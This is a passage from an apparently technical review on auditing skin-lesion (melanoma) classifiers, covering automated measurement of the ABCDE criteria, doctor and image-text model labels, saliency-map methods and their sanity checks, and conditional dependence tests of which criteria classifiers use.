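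Some published alternatives also have faults. *SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) uses the inverse of the compactness formula and the plain ratio of perimeter to area. This ratio halves when a shape doubles in both width and height, so a small round mole scores as more irregular than a large round one. *Explainable Melanoma Diagnosis* uses the average curvature of the outline, which works only if the software ignores the direction of each bend. Any closed outline that does not cross itself turns through 360 degrees in total, so if inward and outward bends have opposite signs, they cancel out around each notch.

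McGill and colleagues' measure is closer to the dermoscopic B. Their program draws eight evenly spaced lines from the lesion's centre and, on each line, compares the brightness of a small patch just inside the edge with one just outside. The score, from 0 to 8, is the number of lines on which the difference exceeds a fixed threshold. However, each line samples only a small part of its segment, and a fixed brightness threshold will probably behave differently on pale and dark skin.

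### Colour

Reimers and colleagues count the dermoscopy rule's six colours by defining a range of hue, saturation and brightness for each one. They treat a colour as present if at least one pixel in the lesion falls within its range.

If a single pixel is enough to count a colour as present, the count is very sensitive to noise. Suppose a lesion covers 50,000 pixels and contains no blue-grey, but camera noise, glare or a hair pushes an average of one pixel in 100,000 into the blue-grey range. If these errors are independent, the chance of wrongly counting blue-grey is about 39%. At one pixel in 10,000, it is over 99%. For a lesion of 10,000 pixels, the chance at the lower error rate is about 10%, so larger lesions will tend to collect more false colours.

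A minimum area helps, but it can exclude a small patch of blue-grey that a dermatologist would count. McGill and colleagues and Ilyosbekov both set the minimum at 5% of the lesion and look for groups of similar pixels instead of named colours. Their method, k-means clustering, divides the pixels into a preset number of groups, even when the lesion is a fairly uniform brown. Ilyosbekov uses six groups, and his two worked examples, a mole and a melanoma, are both counted as having six colours. McGill and colleagues use at most five groups and merge those that look too similar, which is more sensible, but their program can never find all six colours.

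Zhang and colleagues measure how widely the red, green and blue values spread around their averages, rather than counting colours. *Explainable Melanoma Diagnosis* does the same with hue, saturation and brightness. Hue is an angle on a colour wheel, with red at both 0 and 360 degrees, so an ordinary standard deviation treats two nearly identical reds at 5 and 355 degrees as 350 degrees apart. This could matter a good deal because many lesions are reddish brown.

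A noisy measurement makes a real dependence look weaker than it is. If the noise is random, the observed correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the measurement's reliability. Suppose a classifier's scores correlate at 0.30 with a lesion's true number of colours, and the automated count has a reliability of 0.25. The auditor will see a correlation of 0.15. With 100 lesions, a correlation of 0.30 would be statistically significant at the 1% level, but 0.15 would not be significant even at 5%.

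The finding by Reimers and colleagues that most of their classifiers did not rely on colour should be treated with caution, because they counted a colour as present even if it appeared in only one pixel. Since one stray pixel can add a colour, the count is likely to be nearly the same for every lesion. Their sample of about 10,000 images makes up for a lot of random noise, but it can't make up for a count that barely varies. Before accepting that a model ignores colour, an auditor should look at how the counts are distributed and repeat the test with a minimum area for each colour.

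### Dermoscopic structures

Structures such as pigment networks and streaks are hard to define with a formula, so Reimers and colleagues count them from outline masks prepared for the 2018 ISIC competition. The competition's dataset has 2,594 images with five masks each, for pigment network, negative network (pale lines around darker patches), streaks, globules and milia-like cysts (small pale dots).

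These five structures differ from the five in the dermoscopy rule. The rule includes dots and homogeneous areas, which the competition left out, and assigns no points for negative networks or milia-like cysts. The cysts are more typical of seborrhoeic keratoses than of melanomas. A higher count in this collection can therefore mean that a lesion is less likely to be melanoma, so an auditor will learn more by testing each structure separately.

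McGill and colleagues try to detect four structures automatically. Their program records a pigment network if thin dark lines branch at more than 20 points, dots or globules if it finds at least three round blobs, and streaks if it finds more than five straight line segments. Hairs also make straight lines, and the slight blurring the program applies first doesn't remove them.

McGill and colleagues gave their four automated scores, along with the total, to ordinary statistical classifiers. On images from a 1,000-image subset of HAM10000, these classifiers reached an AUC of 0.59 to 0.62, while small neural networks trained on the pixels reached 0.80 to 0.83. McGill and colleagues attribute the lower AUC to the information lost when a whole image is reduced to five numbers. Poor measurement could have the same effect, and their experiment cannot separate the two. A low AUC also doesn't prove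 that the measurements were bad, since the dermoscopy rule did little better with human scores in Carrera's study.

### Diameter and evolution

A mask gives a lesion's width in pixels. To convert that to millimetres, the auditor needs the image's scale, which, as Yousefzadeh and colleagues point out, nobody can infer from the pixels alone. They went through the 25,331 images of the 2019 ISIC competition by hand and kept 19,627 that had no ruler.

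The 6 mm rule has no clear meaning in an image without a scale. Ilyosbekov counts a lesion as large if it is more than 114 pixels across. His example mole measures 213 pixels and his example melanoma 409, so both count as large, but either would measure more pixels in a photograph taken at a higher magnification. The result also depends on how width is defined. Zhang and colleagues use the diameter of a circle with the same area as the lesion, so an oval lesion measuring 8 mm by 4 mm would have a diameter of 5.7 mm and count as small.

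Software can read a ruler that is visible in the image. Yousefzadeh and colleagues pasted artificial rulers into ruler-free images and used them to train one network to find a ruler and another to estimate the number of pixels per millimetre from the spacing of its marks. The average error was 1.5 pixels per millimetre. If the true scale were 50 pixels per millimetre, an error of that size would make a 6.0 mm lesion measure 5.8 or 6.2 mm. But the root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large mistakes, was 6.6, so some estimates must have had much larger errors.

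This also means that an auditor can measure diameter mainly in images that contain a ruler, the best-known shortcut. A fair test would compare large and small lesions only among these images, and even then doctors would have chosen which lesions to measure. Three-dimensional photographs of the whole body may avoid this problem, because the camera system can record real distances. *Grounding Multimodal Large Language Models with Quantitative Skin Attributes* (2025) cites one such collection, SLICE-3D, with 400,000 cropped images of lesions. These images are not dermoscopic, so they would suit an audit of a different kind of classifier.

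Measuring evolution requires at least two images of the same lesion taken some time apart, so Ilyosbekov and Zhang and colleagues leave it out. HAM10000 often has several images of one lesion, but it records the patient's age only to the nearest five years, which is too coarse to show a change over months.

*A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Skin Lesion Classification* (2025) simulates the missing images. A pair of networks learns to turn a picture of a mole into one that resembles a melanoma, and back. The software then generates the images in between and plots the criteria for each one. Because the sequence is generated, any real patient's mole may not have changed this way, so a classifier's response to it is weak evidence of how the classifier would respond to real growth.

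### Labels from doctors

Human labels don't have the formulas' faults, but doctors often disagree about what they see. The table lists the main public collections of these labels. The sizes for Derm7pt and PH2 come from *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (2026), and the figures for SkinCon come from *Pre-trained multimodal large language model enhances dermatological diagnosis using SkinGPT-4*.

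| Collection | Images | Labels | Main weakness for an ABCDE audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derm7pt | 2,022, clinical and dermoscopic | The features of the 7-point checklist | No labels for asymmetry or diameter |
| PH2 | 200, dermoscopic | Lesion outline, asymmetry, colours and several structures | Very small |
| ISIC 2018 structure masks | 2,594, dermoscopic | Outlines of five structures | Only partly matches the dermoscopy rule |
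| SkinCon | 3,886, clinical | 48 general skin concepts, such as papule, ulcer and scale | No labels for asymmetry or border |

PH2 matches the dermoscopy rule most closely, but its 200 images allow few comparisons between lesions that differ in one criterion and match in the others. SkinCon covers skin disease in general. In its larger part, which has 3,230 images, only 22 of the 48 concepts appear in at least 50 images, and the diagnoses were not confirmed by biopsy.

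A more recent set of labels covers part of HAM10000. For *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, 14 dermatologists annotated 3,611 images of 1,981 biopsied moles and melanomas. The researchers told them each diagnosis and asked them to select the features that explained it. This suited the goal of training a model to give explanations, but it makes the labels risky for an audit, because knowing the diagnosis can influence which features a dermatologist marks. If it did, any accurate classifier would seem to follow the labelled features, even if it used others.

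Some labels that appear to have been assigned by a person were computed with formulas. HAM10000 had no ABCD labels, so Zhang and colleagues computed them this way and trained a model to predict them. The model's F1 scores, a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, ranged from 71.6 to 82.1 out of 100 across the four criteria. These scores measure how well the model reproduced the formulas' results, and a dermatologist might disagree with both the model and the formulas.

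### Labels from image-text models

Because human labels are scarce, some researchers use a model that links images to text. The best-known example in dermatology is MONET, from Kim, Gadgil and colleagues (2024). It has one network for images and another for text, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers. Training moves the two lists closer together when the image and text match, and further apart when they don't. *Synthesized clinical notes enable training robust multimodal AI models* reports that MONET was trained on 105,550 pairs of images and text from PubMed articles and textbooks. According to the University of Washington's *MONET helps paint a clearer picture of medical AI systems* (2024), the model can score each image by how well it represents a given concept. An auditor can type in "blue-white veil" and rank thousands of images by that score without labelling any of them.

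Kim and colleagues report that MONET identifies concepts about as well as supervised models trained on clinical images that doctors had annotated, even though it needs no concept labels. This result covers concepts in general, so it doesn't establish how well MONET recognises asymmetry in a dermoscopic image. MONET's score also has no natural unit. An auditor can use it to rank images but must choose the score at which a concept counts as present.

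In the training text, a caption that mentions an irregular border probably belongs to a picture of a melanoma, so the score for "irregular border" may partly measure how much a lesion looks like a melanoma in general. A classifier's output would then rise with the score even if the classifier ignored borders. The auditor can test for this by checking whether the scores still agree with doctors' labels for border irregularity among moles alone.

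Models that write out their findings need at least as much care. *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, warns that such models may produce concepts with little basis in the image. *DermoGPT* (2026) reproduces an answer in which the medical model Lingshu-32B gave the absence of streaks, dots and globules as one reason for diagnosing melanoma. Irregular streaks, dots and globules are signs of melanoma on the 7-point checklist, so their absence should have counted against that diagnosis.

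### Checks before using a measurement

An auditor should compare each measurement with the average score from several experts who don't know the diagnosis. They should do this separately for moles and melanomas, because a measurement that only tracks the diagnosis can still agree well with the experts when the two groups are combined.

The auditor can next test whether the measurements are stable by expanding and shrinking each mask by a few pixels, shifting parts of its edge, and recomputing every value. Real disagreements between annotators are a harder test, and *IMA++* (Abhishek, Kawahara and Hamarneh, 2025) provides them. Among its 2,394 images with several masks, the average Dice was below 0.5 for 236, between 0.5 and 0.8 for 576, and above 0.8 for 1,582. If a lesion's asymmetry score changes from 0 to 2 depending on who drew the outline, the score is too unreliable for an audit. The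 drawing tool may matter too, since some annotators placed points around the edge and joined them with straight lines, while others used software that grew the mask outwards from a point inside the lesion. Straight lines can smooth away small notches, so the auditor should check that the melanomas and the moles have masks made in the same way. The auditor can check the images similarly using the repeated pictures in HAM10000, since two photographs of one lesion from the same visit should give nearly the same values.

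The last check is whether the measurements correlate with lesion size. Some correlation is natural, because melanomas tend to be both larger and more irregular than moles. To find any correlation caused by the measurement method, the auditor can shrink an image and its mask to half their width and measure again. The lesion's asymmetry, compactness and number of colours should barely change. If they change more than that, a classifier that responds only to size could appear to follow all three criteria.

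## Checking where the model looks

Once an auditor can measure the criteria, they can test the classifier. Most researchers start with a saliency map, a heat map of the pixels that most influenced one prediction. Paccotacya-Yanque and colleagues found methods of this kind in 32 of the 42 studies they reviewed. The network processes every pixel, although people often say the map shows where the model looks. At best, a map supports the weakest of the five claims in the earlier table, that the prediction comes from the lesion and not its surroundings.

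### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced one of the most popular methods, gradient-weighted class activation mapping. It uses the output of a network's last convolutional layer, which is a stack of small grids. Each grid records how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image. To explain a melanoma score, the software takes these steps:

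1. It runs the image through the network and stores the grids and the melanoma score, before the network converts the score to a probability.
2. For each cell of each grid, it calculates the gradient, meaning how fast the melanoma score would change if the value in that cell rose slightly.
3. It averages the gradients over each grid, which gives one weight per pattern.
4. At each position, it multiplies every pattern's value by that pattern's weight and adds up the results.
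5. It replaces negative totals with zero.
6. It enlarges the resulting grid to the size of the image and colours it, usually from blue for low heat to red for high heat.

Suppose the model has only two patterns, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2. Where their values are 4 and 5, the heat is 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0. Where their values are 1 and 5, the total is −0.5, so the heat is set to zero. Evidence against melanoma therefore disappears from the map. If a smooth edge lowered the melanoma score, the auditor would need a second map, for the benign score, to have a chance of seeing that effect.

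The grid is also coarse. Selvaraju and colleagues describe grids of 14 by 14 cells. Nunnari, Kadir and Sonntag (2021), in *On the overlap between Grad-CAM saliency maps and explainable visual features*, used one skin-lesion network with 24 by 24 cells and another with 8 by 8. The second network took images 227 pixels wide, so each cell was about 28 pixels wide. A lesion half as wide as the image would be four cells wide, and a small notch in its border would fit inside one cell. Enlarging the grid makes the map look smooth but adds no detail.

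### Occlusion, LIME and SHAP

Other methods hide parts of the image and measure how the score changes. Occlusion covers one patch at a time, and a large drop in the melanoma score suggests that the patch mattered. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM gave very similar results in their example with a small fraction of the computation.

LIME divides the image into patches of similar colour and greys out many combinations of them. It then fits a simple formula that predicts the network's score from which patches are visible, and uses each patch's weight in the formula as its importance.

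SHAP also hides combinations of patches, but it divides the credit by a rule from game theory. Suppose the score is 0.1 with patches A and B both hidden, 0.3 with only A visible, 0.2 with only B visible and 0.8 with both visible. Revealing A adds 0.2 when B is hidden and 0.6 when B is visible, so A gets the average, 0.4. B gets 0.3 in the same way, and together they account for the whole rise of 0.7. With 20 patches, calculating the exact value for one patch would require 524,288 such comparisons. A common version, Kernel SHAP, uses a random sample of combinations instead, so two runs on the same image can give slightly different maps.

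### Turning a map into a number

Only 9 of the 42 studies in the review by Paccotacya-Yanque and colleagues measured the quality of their explanations. For heat maps, the most common method was to compare the map with the lesion's segmentation mask, which can be done in several ways.

In an example image divided into 16 cells, a lesion covers four. The heat is 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 in those four cells and 0.2 in each of the others.

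| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of heat inside the lesion | 2.8 / (2.8 + 2.4) | 54% |
| Average heat inside the lesion | 2.8 / 4 | 0.70 |
| Intersection over union, counting cells above 0.5 as hot | 3 / 4 | 0.75 |
| Intersection over union, counting cells above 0.1 as hot | 4 / 16 | 0.25 |

The share of heat is the easiest measure to interpret, but it depends on the size of the lesion. This lesion fills a quarter of the image, so an even map would have a share of 25%, and 54% is about twice that. If a lesion filled 60% of the image, a share of 54% would mean it had less heat per pixel than the skin around it. An auditor should therefore report the lesion's share of the image beside its share of the heat.

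MelanomaNet illustrates the problem with using the average instead. Ilyosbekov trained this network on 17,731 dermoscopic images to recognise eight diagnoses. It classified 85.6% of 3,800 test images correctly and detected 74.5% of the melanomas. He made heat maps with Grad-CAM++, a variant that weights individual positions differently, and compared them with automatically drawn masks. The average score was 0.60 for the lesion and 0.53 for a band along its border. Ilyosbekov concludes that the model focuses mainly on the lesion and moderately on its border.

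However, the border formula gives the average heat per pixel in the band, and Ilyosbekov describes the lesion measure as similar. A score of 0.60 therefore doesn't mean that 60% of the heat was inside the lesion. To support his conclusion, he would also need the average heat outside the lesion, which he does not report. The border score is also hard to interpret, because one broad patch of heat over the whole lesion would cover much of the band.

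### What the maps have shown on skin lesions

*Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (Young et al., 2019) tests whether equally accurate models produce the same maps. Young and colleagues trained 30 networks of the same design to separate melanomas from moles in HAM10000, varying the training settings and the sample of images. The networks had an average AUC of 0.85 on a test set of 200 melanomas and 200 moles. They then chose three networks with the same AUC and compared their Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. The maps differed by about 20% on average with both methods.

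Kernel SHAP's random sampling accounts for part of its difference. When Young and colleagues ran it twice on the same network and image, the average SSIM was 0.92 instead of 1. Grad-CAM gave identical maps both times, so its 20% reflects real differences between the networks. In one example, two networks with the same AUC disagreed about a lesion. One correctly called it melanoma with 99.9% confidence. The other called it a mole with 99.6% confidence, and its heat map highlighted the dark corners of the photograph.

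Most of the maps were less revealing. For example, all 30 neural networks mistook one mole for a melanoma. The mole had more than one type of pigment network, which can be a sign of melanoma, but Grad-CAM highlighted almost the entire lesion, so it could not show whether the pigment networks had caused the error.

Paccotacya-Yanque and colleagues applied seven explanation methods to one network. Four were heat-map methods (Grad-CAM, LIME, SHAP and Score-CAM, which uses the network's own grids to mask the image), and three were concept methods (CME, ICE and ACE, which groups similar-looking image fragments into concepts). The heat maps disagreed even on images that the network classified correctly and confidently, which suggests that not all of them described the network accurately. Most methods highlighted artefacts in some images, including coloured patches, gel bubbles and ruler marks.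 ACE's results for melanoma were hard to interpret because its main concept resembled a pigment network, but so did parts of its other concepts. Paccotacya-Yanque and colleagues compared the maps by eye and did not measure how much the methods disagreed.

Nunnari and colleagues tested whether the heat falls on the structures that dermatologists look for. They used 1,963 images with at least one structure outlined in the ISIC 2018 masks. For each structure, they chose the heat cut-off that best matched the outlines. Even then, the average intersection over union was no more than about 0.14, compared with 0.307 for the best system in the 2018 competition.

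The low overlap doesn't prove that the networks ignored the structures. Suppose a structure covers 5% of an image and the hot area covers 30%, including the whole structure. The intersection over union is only 5/30, or 0.17, even if the network used only that structure. The best cut-off also ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 depending on the structure and the network, so an auditor who uses 0.5 may get a different answer.

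Nunnari and colleagues hoped that poor overlap might alert doctors to a wrong diagnosis. In one network, the average overlap was 0.135 for melanomas that it classified correctly and 0.086 for those it missed. The other network was more accurate overall, but its overlap did not differ significantly between detected and missed melanomas.

### Asymmetry and colour variety are not places

A heat map gives each part of the image a value, but most of the ABCDE criteria describe the lesion as a whole. Asymmetry is a difference between the lesion's two halves. A network that compared them might produce heat on one half, on both or along the edge, and none of these maps would be distinctive. Colour variety depends on how many colours the lesion contains, and diameter on how far apart its edges are. A network that used only asymmetry, one that used only the number of colours and one that used only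 size could all produce a map with heat across the whole lesion.

Border irregularity has a more definite location, but a saliency map could also highlight the edge because of its curvature or the contrast between dark pigment and pale skin. Dermoscopic structures can be easier to locate, but *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (2020) notes that the visible signs of different skin diseases can overlap and usually spread across the image, which makes them poorly suited to saliency maps.

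Some researchers have tried to avoid this problem by asking dermatologists to grade the heat map for asymmetry and compare the grade with the lesion's. In one such test on 100 melanomas, LIME had the highest rate of exact agreement, at 57.5%. But LIME divides an image into irregular patches, so its maps are almost always asymmetric. Most melanomas are too, so the two grades can agree even if the network ignores asymmetry. The test also included no moles, so it could not show whether symmetric lesions produced symmetric maps.

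Recent papers still treat heat on the lesion as evidence of how the network decides. *A Dual-Stream Feature Learning Framework with Adaptive Bio-Inspired Protozoa–Starfish Optimization* presents maps in which the heat stays within the lesion, and suggests that background content does not drive the network's decisions. It also reports broader heat on malignant lesions, extending across areas of mixed pigment towards the edge. A network that responded only to lesion size could produce the same pattern if the malignant lesions were larger. *DVM-SLC* is more careful, describing a dermatologist's review of one case from each of 11 diagnoses and cautioning that the results are not quantitative evidence of how accurately the maps locate anything.

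### Maps that barely depend on the model

A heat map can look convincing even if it contains little information about the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a test for this, which replaces a trained network's learned settings with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting nearest the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that describes the network should change substantially.

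Plain gradient maps, which show how sensitive the score is to each pixel, passed the test, as did Grad-CAM. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed even when every layer was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies those maps by Grad-CAM's, also failed. The two methods that failed produced images much like those from an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without using a trained network.

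Young and colleagues point out that this failure is particularly misleading for melanoma, because the edge of a lesion matters for diagnosis. A map that traces every outline will also trace a ragged border, and a dermatologist could easily take this as evidence that the classifier uses border irregularity.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a new network on them. The network memorised the wrong labels but did no better than guessing on new images. Guided Backpropagation and integrated gradients still highlighted plausible parts of the pictures. Integrated gradients adds up gradients as a blank image is gradually changed into the real one, and many of its values switched between positive and negative. Someone judging the maps by eye could have thought they came from a properly trained network.

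Whether a method passes can depend on how the auditor compares the maps. Adebayo and colleagues judged that Grad-CAM passed overall, although its SSIM scores in the layer-by-layer test on everyday photographs stayed close to those of the two methods that failed. Young and colleagues repeated the layer-by-layer test on a skin-lesion network, also using SSIM. Randomising the first group of layers reduced the similarity of Grad-CAM's maps by 23%, and each further step reduced it by 2% to 4%. The maps depended on the network, but the first drop was only slightly larger than the 20% difference between equally accurate networks.

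*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) criticizes the test, arguing that other factors can confound the comparison between a trained and a random network. On tasks designed to remove those factors, guided and plain backpropagation did equally well. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, treats the test as a necessary condition that even the simplest explanation method should meet. Passing it shows only that a map depends on the network, and the map may still describe the network badly.

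### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

The dark corners that Young and colleagues found suggest that maps are a good way to discover shortcuts. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by deliberately giving networks shortcuts. One network estimated age groups from hand X-rays. Adebayo and colleagues added a hospital tag to the youngest group's training images and confirmed that the network relied on it. They also used a striped pattern and a blurred background as shortcuts, and repeated the work on knee X-rays and dog photographs.

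The heat maps highlighted the tag when the test images contained it. But an auditor who does not suspect the tag may look only at images without it, where there is no tag to highlight. The methods also did not reliably reveal when a model relied on blur, even when the researchers knew to look for it. In skin photographs, lighting or a colour cast could cause the same difficulty because, like blur, it affects the whole picture.

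The maps also highlighted the tag when the network did not rely on it. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag. For the hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.65 to 0.81 when the network relied on the tag, and still 0.46 to 0.61 when it did not. A conspicuous object can be highlighted whether or not it affects the diagnosis, so a highlighted ruler does not prove that a skin-lesion classifier uses rulers.

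They also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. For networks with a shortcut, the median rating was 4 without any explanation and 3 with heat maps, and it was still 3 when participants had been warned about possible shortcuts. Only participants who received both a warning and results from concept activation vectors, which test for named features, clearly rejected these networks.

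The experiments did not include Grad-CAM or skin images, so they don't show how often a Grad-CAM audit of a melanoma classifier would miss a shortcut. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also challenges the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts effectively. The properties of dark corners may help explain why Young and colleagues succeeded, since dark corners are visible, have a fixed position and were present in the images they inspected. A shortcut without those properties would be much harder to find in a heat map.

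### Heat outside the lesion can be sound

An auditor can also make the opposite mistake of treating all heat on the background as a fault. Actinic keratoses are rough patches that develop after years of sun exposure and can turn into cancer. The skin around them is also sun-damaged, which is a real clue to the diagnosis.

A network trained on the seven diagnoses in HAM10000 appears to have learned to use sun damage in the surrounding skin as a clue to actinic keratosis. For each image, researchers divided the heat map's average value per pixel in the background by its average inside the lesion. The mean ratio was 0.48 when the network predicted actinic keratosis or the closely related early cancers in the same class, and 0.32 for other predictions. The researchers then taught 189 medical students to check the surrounding skin for sun damage. The students' rate of correct diagnoses for these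 lesions rose from 32.5% to 47.3%.

The students saw the same images before and after the lesson, and there was no comparison group, so a second look may account for some of the improvement. The result also doesn't prove that the network used sun damage, since the heat shows only that something in the background mattered. But it is a good reason to ask a dermatologist what is in the highlighted skin before calling the model's use of it a shortcut. In a classifier that only separates melanomas from moles, background heat would still conflict with a claim that the model relies on the ABCDE criteria alone, because all five describe the lesion.

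### Running a saliency check

The auditor should choose images at random, because a few attractive examples can hide a problem. If a visible shortcut affects 2% of predictions, a random sample of 50 maps has a 36% chance of including no affected cases. With 150 maps, the chance falls to about 5%. The sample should include wrong predictions and images with rulers, ink or dark corners.

The share of heat inside the lesion also needs a baseline that accounts for the lesion's position. Photographers usually centre the lesion, so a map that always highlighted the middle of the image would score well. The auditor can check for this by measuring how much heat falls inside each lesion's mask when the heat map comes from a different image. If the share barely drops, the original score is weak evidence that the map follows the lesion.

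The green-square controls described earlier also show whether the method highlights conspicuous objects that the classifier does not use.

With these precautions, a saliency check can identify suspicious regions and give some evidence that a prediction comes from the lesion. It cannot show that the classifier uses asymmetry, that more colours raise the melanoma score, or that no shortcut exists. Even a clear result about location needs to be confirmed by changing the image, for example by filling the dark corners with matching skin and checking whether the score changes.

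## Testing whether predictions vary with each criterion

An auditor who has measured the criteria can check whether the classifier's score varies with each one, including asymmetry and colour variety, which a heat map cannot show the classifier using. Conditional dependence tests and concept activation vectors both check this without altering the images. The tests need only the classifier's scores, so they work even on a commercial product whose inner workings are secret, while concept activation vectors require access to the network's internal activity.

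### Comparing lesions with the same diagnosis

A classifier's scores can correlate with a criterion across all the test images even if the classifier does not use that criterion. For an accurate classifier, scores will usually correlate positively with asymmetry, because melanomas get higher scores and are also more asymmetric. In the invented example below, the classifier does not use asymmetry at all.

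| | Asymmetric lesions | Symmetric lesions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 melanomas | 80, average score 0.8 | 20, average score 0.8 |
| 100 moles | 20, average score 0.2 | 80, average score 0.2 |
| All 200 lesions | 100, average score 0.68 | 100, average score 0.32 |

Across all 200 lesions, the asymmetric ones score 0.36 higher on average than the symmetric ones, and the correlation between asymmetry and score would be 0.6 if every melanoma scored exactly 0.8 and every mole exactly 0.2. But the difference in scores disappears when the auditor compares melanomas only with melanomas and moles only with moles.

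In *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks*, Reimers, Runge and Denzler tried this on a network whose workings they knew. They trained it to tell noisy pictures of a box from noisy pictures of a cross. It had a single six-pixel filter, so they could see from the filter which small pattern it had learned. Seven patterns of that size occurred in every box and in no cross, and each explained at least 97.8% of the variation in the network's output. When they held the class fixed, only the pattern that matched the filter was still significantly related to the output. The p-values for the other six ranged from 0.38 to 0.98.

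The method is based on Reichenbach's common cause principle. If two quantities are statistically dependent, then one causes the other or something else causes both. A classifier's score cannot cause a lesion's asymmetry. In Reimers, Runge and Denzler's diagram of how a classifier learns and makes predictions, only the true diagnosis can cause both the score and the asymmetry. If the score still varies with asymmetry among lesions with the same diagnosis, they conclude that the classifier uses asymmetry.

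The auditor should compare lesions with the same exact diagnosis, not just the same "melanoma" or "benign" label. A benign group may contain both moles and seborrhoeic keratoses. If the classifier scores the two differently, it will appear to respond to any criterion on which they differ. Log-odds are again better than probabilities, which barely vary within a diagnosis when the classifier is very confident.

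### Three tests and a vote

The 2021 study by Reimers and colleagues applied three dependence tests to each feature.

Partial correlation subtracts the average for the diagnosis from both the criterion and the score, then correlates what is left. If melanomas average 1.5 for asymmetry and 0.8 for the score, a melanoma with values of 2 and 0.7 contributes +0.5 and −0.1. The software then shuffles the values 1,000 times to estimate how strong a correlation would arise by chance. The observed correlation is significant if it is stronger than 99% of those from the shuffled values. This test detects only straight-line relationships.

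The fast conditional independence test checks whether a decision tree, which splits the data with a series of yes-or-no questions, can predict one quantity from the other. It can detect curved relationships, but it is not strictly a test of dependence and is known to fail in some cases.

The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion is a kernel test, meaning that it uses similarities between pairs of lesions. It tests whether lesions with similar values for an ABCDE criterion also tend to have similar classifier scores, after subtracting the average for each diagnosis. It can detect curved relationships too, but the result depends on how close two values must be to count as similar. The calculation is so large that Reimers and colleagues ran it on only 1,000 randomly chosen images.

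Even with averages subtracted, the kernel test can result in a false positive when asymmetry and the score are unrelated within each diagnosis. This can happen if both vary more among melanomas than among moles, because large deviations in one will then tend to occur with large deviations in the other in the combined data.

Because the tests often disagreed, Reimers and colleagues counted a feature as used if at least two of the three detected it. In a 2022 follow-up, *Investigating Neural Network Training on a Feature Level using Conditional Independence*, Penzel, Reimers and colleagues cite a mathematical proof that no test of this kind is reliable for every distribution of continuous data. They kept the vote but replaced partial correlation and the decision tree with stricter tests. They also changed the kernel test to shuffle values only within each diagnosis. On a simpler task with handwritten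 digits, one of the new tests flagged nearly every feature throughout training, so a vote was still necessary.

### Which criteria the classifiers appeared to use

Reimers and colleagues rebuilt two published systems. One follows a 2018 design by Fábio Perez and colleagues, with separate models for melanoma and seborrhoeic keratosis. Each model combines its predictions for 26 or 64 altered copies of an image. The other is a small version of the ensemble that Nils Gessert and colleagues used to win the 2019 ISIC competition. It averages the predictions of five networks to score eight diagnoses. The study covered 23 outputs, one from each of 15 Perez models and eight from the ensemble. Reimers and colleagues report melanoma AUCs of 0.85 to 0.89 for the Perez models and 0.80 for the ensemble.

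Reimers and colleagues began with four control features that should have little or no bearing on the diagnosis: the lesion's orientation in the photograph, its symmetry about a randomly chosen axis, the image's number in the ISIC archive, and the digit that a handwriting classifier assigned to the lesion's outline. Testing each feature against 23 outputs made 92 cases. They report that the vote flagged two, both for the image number in the Gessert ensemble, but their detailed results contain a third, for random-axis symmetry in the ensemble's score for vascular lesions. In a talk covering 32 outputs, they reported a similar rate, with four flags in 128 cases.

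Some of these may not be false alarms. Penzel and colleagues also found that their networks used the image number, and they explained that images from one source have consecutive numbers. If a network recognises a clinic's style of photography, its scores will therefore vary with the number. The kernel test is a bigger concern because by itself it flagged 12 of the 92 control cases (13%), when a 1% threshold should produce about one. A detection by the kernel test alone is therefore weak evidence.

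The table gives the number of outputs that at least two tests flagged for each of the other features.

| Feature | Perez melanoma models (9) | Perez keratosis models (6) | Gessert ensemble (8) | All outputs (23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Border | 9 | 0 | 6 | 15 |
| Colour | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Dermoscopic structures | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Age | 9 | 6 | 5 | 20 |
| Sex | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
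| Skin colour | 2 | 6 | 6 | 14 |
| Coloured patches | 9 | 5 | 8 | 22 |

The strongest results are for asymmetry and border in the Perez melanoma models, where all three tests agreed every time. The vote flagged neither feature in any of the keratosis models, which had the same network designs and measurements, as one would hope for a rule meant to identify melanoma. However, the nine melanoma models use only three network designs, each with three ways of combining predictions, so they are not nine independent confirmations.

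The tests did not establish that the Gessert ensemble uses asymmetry, but they do not rule it out. The kernel test flagged asymmetry in five of the eight outputs, including melanoma, but the other two tests did not support this. The published ensemble was also much larger than the five networks that Reimers and colleagues trained, so it may have used other features.

Colour was flagged in only six of the 23 outputs, but those six include four of the ten that score melanoma. Reimers and colleagues suggest that networks may favour shape over colour. The 2022 results of Penzel and colleagues don't support this as a general rule, because both of the networks they trained on more than 33,000 images of melanomas and moles relied heavily on the same colour count. That one-pixel count was crude and had gaps between its colour ranges, so it could easily have hidden a weaker dependence in the earlier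 models.

The two networks in the follow-up had the same design but different starting points. One was first trained on everyday photographs and relied more on the border. The other started from random settings and used dermoscopic structures instead, as did another network trained the same way. An auditor therefore can't assume that a classifier uses a criterion just because another classifier with the same design does.

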